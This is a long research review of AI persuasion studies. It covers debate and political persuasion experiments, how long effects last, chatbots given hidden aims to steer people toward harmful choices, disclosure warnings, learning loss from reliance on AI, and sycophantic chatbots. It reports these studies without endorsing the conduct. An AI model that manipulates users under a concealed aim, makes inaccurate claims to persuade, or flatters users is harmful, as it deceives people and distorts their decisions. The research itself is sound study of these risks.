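The meaning of the finding changed in stages as it was reported. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a summary of the research, reported that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive "64% of the time" but left out that this figure excludes ties. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported that GPT-4 "reliably wins debates" and becomes even more persuasive with personal details, but without those details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was small enough to be due to chance.

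Lachman's article presented how often AI won as a measure of how much more persuasive it was. Stuff then ran the article in South Africa on May 13, 2026, as *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, and The Tyee ran it in Canada two weeks later as *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour*. Both outlets left the figure unchanged.

Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot subtly reshaping your mind?*, a short item for readers to discuss, left personalisation out of the claim itself, saying that a new study had found AI to be "65% more persuasive than humans". It attributed AI's power to its access to private conversations and relationship struggles, although GPT-4 had received only six demographic facts in the study. Lachman had also written that AI models "tend to flatter users", but the item turned this into a finding by researchers that chatbots are "programmed to flatter us".

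Part of the claim has also since lost its support in the research. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, four months after Lachman's article, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, acknowledged a calculation error. The corrected p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if personal information had no effect, rose from 0.04 to 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Personal information may still help, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

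A 2023 version of GPT-4 that knew six facts about a person did better in a short typed debate than members of the public did. This gives some support to people who worry about AI persuasion. But a sceptical reader who looks up the number will find that the headline overstated it, and may then dismiss the sounder parts of the warning too.

### Did people take the warning more seriously in 2026?

In 2026 the heads of AI companies gave warnings of their own, which might have made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. But they had already done so in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly but remained very low. The share of people worried about losing control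 of AI stayed around 60% across polls up to 2025.

Polls that repeated a question in 2026 differ on whether public views of AI changed. Views worsened in Quinnipiac's surveys between April 2025 and March 2026 but held steady in the Annenberg surveys between early 2026 and the summer. Neither pollster asked whether people believed the warnings.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raises the possibility that concern has grown since 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93% of his audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. But the paper also cites a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The three figures come from different populations, and reading them as a trend would imply that agreement fell sharply within a year and then more than doubled.

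When company heads warn that their own product is dangerous, some people will believe them because the admission could reduce sales. Others, who share Vinsel's suspicion, may hear only another boast. To find out which reaction is more common, pollsters would need to ask the same people every year whether they believe the warning and what they think the speaker stands to gain from it.

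## How far can an AI that is set up to persuade change minds?

When researchers tell a chatbot to argue one side of a political issue, a single conversation usually moves people's average opinion by about 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift fades, and in the longest follow-up so far, fewer than two points remained after five to ten months. The best chatbots now beat debate champions at persuading people in typed conversation, mainly because they can make more claims in the same time. But the researchers paid people to take part, and nobody seems to have measured directly how much of the effect remains when people can ignore the chatbot.

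### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for free bus travel. They first ask each participant to rate the idea from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign people either to a chatbot told to argue for free buses or to one that chats about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the idea again. If average support is 58 in the first group and 50 in the other (the control group), the chatbot's effect is eight points. People seldom give exactly the same rating twice, so without a control group the researchers could mistake ordinary wavering for persuasion. Some researchers also contact participants weeks or months later to see whether the change lasted.

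An average shift of eight points could mean that everybody moved by eight points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 while the rest stayed where they were. Where people start on the scale also matters. Somebody who goes from 46 to 54 has changed sides, but somebody who goes from 10 to 18 still opposes free buses and would probably vote as before.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked Americans three questions about immigration, each on a five-point scale. A conversation with a chatbot raised the average answer by 0.36 points, equivalent to about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. The share of people in favour rose by about 13 percentage points, enough to give a proposal with 40%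 support a majority, at least on the day.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest test of AI persuasion. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with chatbots about political issues. Participants had to complete at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. The study covered 19 LLMs and 707 issues. Several of the researchers belong to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

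Conversations with the model moved opinion 41% to 52% further than a 200-word argument by the same model, which some participants read instead.

Post-training mattered more than a model's size. It is the stage after a model has been trained on a huge amount of text, when developers train it further to behave as they want. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but post-trained differently, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add only 1.6 points.

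They also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a program on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, had a chatbot write at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and the safeguards that large companies put on their own products would not stop it.

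Many people fear that a chatbot will study their personality and find the argument that works on them in particular. In these experiments, personal information added less than half a point on average and never more than one point. This is consistent with the corrected result of Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment.

The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Models that followed it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their own experiences, did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

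Models that made more factual claims also got more of them wrong. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to provide information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

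The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 or more claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones.

This makes the conversations hard to classify under Google DeepMind's distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. The chatbot gives reasons and evidence that people could in principle check, but nobody can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation. If a third of those claims are wrong, the person has changed their mind partly because of false claims.

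### Against campaign advertisements and professional persuaders

A chatbot's effect is easier to judge beside the persuasion people already encounter from advertisements, campaigners and relatives. In the immigration study by Chen and colleagues, which had 5,198 participants, some people talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, about the same as the video's 0.35.

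In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and covered three issues, including a conservative argument against raising the minimum wage. The advertisements did as well as conversations with a newer Claude model, and slightly better on one measure.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026) reported two survey experiments in which seven newer models, taken together, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The models were considerably more persuasive when they argued for a policy, which was the Democratic position, than when they argued against it.

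Skilled human persuaders have not kept up either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against several groups of people between October 2025 and May 2026. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants typed messages back and forth with a partner, without being told whether it was a person or a machine. In the three experiments on political opinion, the effects compared with a neutral chat were:

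| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
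| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

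The AI's advantage came largely from producing many arguments quickly. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that AI has found a secret way to influence minds.

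The result may also depend on the conversations being typed. People talk much faster than they type, and a canvasser on a doorstep has a face and a voice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so AI's lead may not extend to a friend or a family doctor.

The same research also tested whether an AI could persuade people to give money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, but this test measured behavior, while most persuasion experiments measure only what people say.

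None of these experiments changed a real vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in Nature by Lin and others as evidence that AI can shift voters' preferences, but they list choosing a candidate among the high-stakes decisions where AI's persuasiveness may differ.

### How long does the change last?

Part of the effect lasts for weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In the immigration study, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points after five weeks, so more than half remained. The effect of the teacher's video lasted about as well.

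Most of the persuasive effect had faded by the following year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the political issues again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

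These studies used different models and issues, so their figures cannot be combined into a single curve. They do suggest that a conversation in the last weeks before an election could still be affecting people when they vote, whereas the effect of one the previous winter would have almost worn off.

A single conversation of about 14 minutes still left a surprisingly durable effect of two points, and many people talk to chatbots every day. Repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it. People might also get used to a chatbot's arguments, or hear the other side elsewhere. The experiments have not tested what happens over repeated conversations, which is probably the most important gap for anyone worried about a slow change in public opinion.

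### Would anyone listen without being paid?

Almost all of these participants came from websites that pay people to answer surveys. They had set aside the time, were looking at the screen, and knew they had to talk to somebody, whereas a voter who gets a political message while making dinner can delete it.

Chen and colleagues build their study around this objection. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. However good a chatbot's arguments are, it can't persuade people who never open it. Experiments mostly measure acceptance, while campaigns spend much of their money on reception, through advertising, phone calls and knocking on doors.

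How many people a chatbot persuades depends partly on how many will talk to it. Suppose a campaign sends a chatbot's opening message to 100,000 people and 2% of them have a full conversation. If support rises by 13 percentage points among those 2,000 people, as it did in the immigration study, the campaign gains 260 supporters. If all 100,000 had been paid to take part, it would have gained 13,000. If the effect fades as fast as it did in that study, about 150 of the 260 will remain after five weeks. The 2% is only a guess, and the gain is proportional to it.

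Chen and colleagues used simulations to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting that person's attention. They did not observe how many voters would choose to talk to a political chatbot. The estimate was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional campaigning. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the version published in a political science journal gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75. The researchers concluded that traditional methods were still much easier to use on a large scale, because a campaign can buy more television time more easily than it can buy more conversations.

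There is some evidence that people will talk for longer than they have to. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. However, they were already taking a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding political discussions elsewhere.

The objection is strongest against a campaign that has to attract people to an unfamiliar chatbot, and much weaker against a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The owner of such a chatbot doesn't need to pay for their attention. It would still face other difficulties, since most users want help with something like an email or a recipe and would notice if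 the answer turned to immigration. But some users do ask about immigration, and they listen to the answer because they want to know.

### What happens when the chatbot has a hidden aim?

In the political experiments, participants could usually tell within a message or two which side their partner was on. A chatbot that pretends to be a neutral adviser is closer to what people mean by manipulation.

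Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people. Each participant imagined an everyday situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a close friend. They rated four possible choices, one good and three harmful in different ways, then talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the choices again. One of the harmful choices was a fitness tracker that looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually cost more than the buyer's budget.

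The researchers gave each participant one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had secret instructions to steer the person towards one of the harmful choices. A third agent had the same secret aim and a list of psychological tactics, including guilt, charm and false urgency. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful choice in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3% with the manipulative one and 41.5% with the one that had the list of tactics. In the financial situations, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The paper gives the neutral agent's financial figure as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, so the difference between the neutral and manipulative agents is less certain there.

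A later version of the paper reports its results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of something in one group divided by the odds in another. The emotional figures above can serve as an example:

Manipulative agent: 0.423 ÷ 0.577 = 0.733

Neutral agent: 0.128 ÷ 0.872 = 0.147

Odds ratio: 0.733 ÷ 0.147 = 5.0

The share of people who made a harmful switch rose from 12.8% to 42.3%, making it 3.3 times as large, not five times. Odds ratios make an increase look larger than the percentages do unless the event is rare.

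Sabour and colleagues report that people had higher odds of favouring an option when a manipulative agent was secretly promoting it than when they talked to a neutral agent. The odds ratios for the two manipulative agents were 5.24 and 7.96 in financial choices, and 5.52 and 5.71 in emotional ones. If a quarter of people would favour the option after talking to a neutral agent, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that share to 64%, and 7.96 would raise it to 73%.

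A list of psychological tactics gave the agent no clear advantage overall. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough and that manipulation requires no special expertise. But even the agent without the list knew each participant's personality traits and had instructions to consider their vulnerabilities before it replied. The experiment therefore shows that the tactics add little when an agent already has this information and these instructions, but it did not test an agent that had only a hidden aim.

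The choices were also hypothetical. Participants did not have to buy a fitness tracker or risk losing a friend, and people may follow advice more casually when a mistake has no real consequences.

In a more recent experiment, AI still swayed people when they had money at stake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual investment funds, one of which was always the better deal, though not obviously so. Participants earned more if they chose well, according to a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release. A chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

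People are easy to persuade about an unfamiliar fund because they have no strong opinion about it and good reason to ask for help. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to persuasion about politics or religion, but quite a good one for insurance, mortgages and medicines.

People also differ a lot in how much a chatbot changes their beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful (for example, making the person more dependent on AI) or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. According to *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a news report on the research, the median shift was 3.3 points when the chatbot served interests other than the user's,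 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 22.

A spread that wide around such a small median means that most people hardly moved while some moved a very long way. An average shift would describe neither group well. A slider can easily end up three points from where it was by chance, so the typical participant may not have been influenced. Any danger concerns the minority who moved a long way.

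Shen and colleagues also tried several automatic methods for detecting manipulative language, but the scores had almost no relationship to how far people's beliefs had moved. A reader can be unmoved by language that looks manipulative and persuaded by a gentle suggestion that these methods don't flag. A company that screens its chatbot for guilt trips and flattery might reduce what Google DeepMind calls process harm, but it would learn little about whether anyone had changed their mind.

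### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

An AI can influence people without arguing with them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, describe a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others in which a writing assistant suggested phrases that favoured one side of an issue as people wrote about it. People who received these suggestions were more likely to adopt that side's view. They may take the opinion in a suggested phrase for their own because they are writing the sentence.

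In the study by Sabour and colleagues, most people did not seem to notice that anything was wrong, and more than three-quarters found the manipulative agents helpful. The researchers asked for general impressions without mentioning hidden motives. In the financial situations, 13% of people who had met the plain manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those who had met the agent with the list of tactics. The tactics made the agent easier to detect and, overall, no more effective. In the emotional situations, fewer than one in ten people raised such a suspicion about either agent. The real figures may be higher, since people can have a suspicion and not write it down.

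People are also bad at noticing when a chatbot gets its facts wrong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as likely as true ones to make participants feel they had learned something. This seriously weakens the idea that public distrust of AI will protect people, because distrust only helps if people distrust the false answers.

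A chatbot may still influence people who distrust it. Song and colleagues had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that always agreed with them, always disagreed, or stayed balanced. People trusted the disagreeing chatbot less but were more likely to change their opinions after using it. This is weak evidence because the study was small, and being open to an opposing argument may be a good thing.

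Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make very little difference to how persuasive it is. In the immigration study, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or claimed to be human. People often know without being told. In a labelling experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no label still said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot.

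Telling people that the chatbot is trying to change their minds works better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing this intention reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two American experiments, with 3,208 participants in total, in which a warning before the conversation cut the effect by about 46% (confidence interval 33% to 58%), so about half of the influence remained.

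Disclosure has been less useful when people want to buy something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. Even with a "Sponsored" label on those products and a warning beforehand, 55.5% of participants chose one of them, only slightly fewer than without the label and warning. When the chatbot was told to hide its intention, only 40.7% chose a promoted product, perhaps because it had to promote the products less forcefully. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot was also just as influential when people knew that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice.

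The difference may lie in what people want from the conversation. Someone who learns that a chatbot is trying to win their vote can refuse to change their mind and lose nothing. A shopper still has to choose a product, and the chatbot may be the only source of advice available.

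## Does ordinary reliance on AI change how people think?

Ordinary reliance on AI does change how people think in the short run, even when nobody intends it to. People who take answers from a chatbot tend to do worse when they try similar tasks without it right afterwards, while people who ask it for explanations often learn more than those who have no AI. Chatbots that agree with their users can make them more extreme and more certain of their views. The experiments have been too short to show whether years of use leave people less able to think.

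A driver who always uses satellite navigation might get lost when her phone dies because she never learned the route, because she has forgotten it, or because she knows it but is out of the habit of reading road signs. In the last case, she will manage after ten minutes. She has lost an ability only if she has forgotten the route. Even an experiment that varied people's access to AI for months could show a lasting loss only if the researchers tested everyone again later, to see whether practice restores the skill.

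### Do people think less while AI is helping?

The best-known study of this subject, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), measured the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays. It divided them into three equal groups, which used ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools. Each person wrote three essays this way. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The four sessions took place over four months. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students from universities around Boston, who had 20 minutes to answer questions from an American college admission test.

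The students wore caps of electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers measured connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes were statistically related. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. ChatGPT users were also worse at quoting from essays they had just finished, and felt less ownership of them. When they later wrote unaided, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start.

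Only that last result suggests an effect that outlasts the use of the tool, and it comes from the part of the study with 18 people. They were also rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, which may take a different kind of effort from starting afresh. People who switched from no tools to ChatGPT showed more brain connectivity, the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots simply reduced brain activity.

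Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on* *Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the original study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object to how the study counted brain connections. A connection counted as significant for one group if it was stronger there than in another group, so a low count does not show that a group's brain activity was weak overall. People who used a search engine could also quote their essays as well as people who used nothing, which does not fit well with the idea that people lose more as they get more help. The quoting result has a simple explanation, since people are better at remembering sentences they composed than sentences they pasted.

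Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain" and could not show whether habitual use changes thinking in the long term. More brain connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can be a sign of inefficient thinking or of being overwhelmed.

People also report putting less effort into thinking when they use AI at work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers. They described 936 occasions on which they had used AI at work, and said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own skills reported more. Much of the remaining effort went into checking the AI's output and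 fitting it to the job.

The survey relied on people's memory of their own thinking and did not test their skills. A worker who trusts AI with routine emails without thinking about them may be making a sensible choice. But Lee and colleagues point to a problem with automation that the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described decades before chatbots. Automating the routine cases leaves people with only the difficult ones, and takes away the practice they need to handle them.

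### What happens when people lose access to AI?

The strongest evidence that AI can interfere with learning comes from a study at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in autumn 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some students practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions.

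Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students with textbooks. When they took an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than the textbook group, the equivalent of scoring about 50 instead of 60. Students whose chatbot gave hints largely avoided this harm, but they did not do significantly better in the exam than those with textbooks.

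The Turkish students failed to learn a skill that their classmates learned in the same lessons, because the chatbot did the exercises meant to teach it. They did not lose a skill they already had. For a teenager, failing to learn a skill may matter just as much as losing one, but the remedy is to do the exercises.

Adults who lose access to AI can also do worse, within minutes, at things they learned years ago. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments in which 1,222 Americans were given problems to solve online. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

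| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more people who were weak at math remained in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

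People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, but the participants without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers also changes how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working it out feel like more effort than before. Irritation may also explain some of the skipping, since the AI was removed without warning and participants were paid the same whether or not they tried. The tests came immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

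In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly used the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints. Part of that gap may come from existing differences between the two groups. Another 37 people had the assistant but reported not using it, and they solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. They can't have benefited from a tool they didn't use, so they were probably more diligent or better at fractions to begin with.

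### When AI helps people learn

A similar experiment at an American college found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

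On the first test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. The test had five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question. A week later, the gain was 3.9 points and just short of statistical significance. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, but no one did during the second. The researchers estimate that the rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain on the first test.

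The circumstances explain much of the difference from the fraction experiments. The students knew that a test was coming and that their payment depended on it, while the adults doing fractions received a flat fee and had little reason to learn anything. The students also had a fixed amount of time. Those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching, and most asked ChatGPT to explain things.

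Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays, but they had no advantage a week later when they wrote alone. These students made up only 9% of those who used AI, probably fewer than ten people, so this result is fragile. Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, students did better on later tests if the researchers had pushed them to use AI as a tutor, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes.

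Across 14 other experiments, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 58% of it. The average includes tools built for teaching, which often refuse to give answers, so it does not measure the effect of ordinary chatbots. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites a separate review of 19 studies that also found an average benefit, though results varied widely between studies.

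Results for people at work are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools scored substantially worse when tested without it. Experienced lawyers can presumably see what is good about a draft and borrow it, but beginners may not be able to.

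### Is there any evidence of a lasting loss?

The best long-term data come from ALEKS, a website on which American students practise mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning records from 2015 to 2025. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot because students must move points on the screen. If AI had changed how students study, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

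It fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students over the next eleven quarters. Among middle school students it fell by 9%, and ten-year-olds showed no detectable change. In a separate set of placement tests, response times on word problems fell when students took the test unsupervised but not when someone was watching. The unsupervised students were probably getting help rather than solving the problems faster themselves.

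Students' knowledge seems to have suffered. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, the odds would drop from 1.5 to 1.125, and about 53% would answer correctly. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Cheating with AI would push the two results in opposite directions, which a change in teaching or in the students would be unlikely to do.

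But Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. The figures on study time and test results also come from different students, so they can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who did badly. The estimated fall in supervised results is based on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. As in Turkey, the students probably never learned the material properly, rather than learning it and then forgetting it.

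The closest thing to evidence that people can lose a skill they already had comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of several medical centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients, workload or staff could also explain the drop. A randomised trial could settle the matter, and it ought to be a priority because cancer is at stake.

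### Chatbots that agree with their users

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments on sycophancy by Steve Rathje and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to affirm some participants' views on gun control and to question others'. A third group talked to the model when it had no special instructions, and a control group discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

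People who talked to the agreeable chatbot became more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The agreeable one also led people to rate themselves further above average on various desirable traits.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, the researchers separated flattery from information by having some chatbots only praise or criticise the person's view while others also supplied facts. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while praise made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore remove every compliment from its chatbot and still entrench people's opinions if it kept choosing facts that suited them. Participants judged the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, so they would have been on guard only against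 the chatbot that moderated their views.

These conversations were short, and the results have appeared only as a preprint, so other researchers had not formally reviewed them. The agreeable chatbot had also been told to agree, so how much this matters in daily life depends on how agreeable chatbots are without that instruction.

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured chatbot sycophancy and its effects in a 2026 paper in *Science*. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots affirmed users almost 50% more than human judges did in the same situations. If people would side with the user in 40 cases out of 100, chatbots would do so in nearly 60. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and preferred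 it.

People prefer chatbots that agree with them because agreement is pleasant, and because a person who believes he is right will naturally regard a chatbot that confirms it as accurate. This preference helps explain sycophancy, since developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like. A chatbot that tells a man he owes his sister an apology may get a lower rating than one that takes his side, even if its advice is better.

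A chatbot that disagrees with people can weaken even stubborn beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 then argued against it, answering the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The chatbot had instructions to change people's minds, so this is a benefit of deliberate persuasion. A sycophantic chatbot may not challenge the same theory.

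### Do people start to write and think alike?

AI help often, but not always, makes people's work more similar. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. The ideas made individual stories more creative but reduced the variety among them. Other researchers found less variety when people brainstormed with AI, and customer-support workers with an AI assistant began to write more like one another.

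Contractor and Reyes looked for the same effect in their students' essays and found none. On a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, essays by students without AI averaged 0.788, and access to AI changed the average by 0.003. They suggest that people's answers converge when a task has a right answer or when people take their ideas from the AI, while an open essay question leaves room for different answers. Many of their students had also used ChatGPT to understand the subject rather than to draft the essay.

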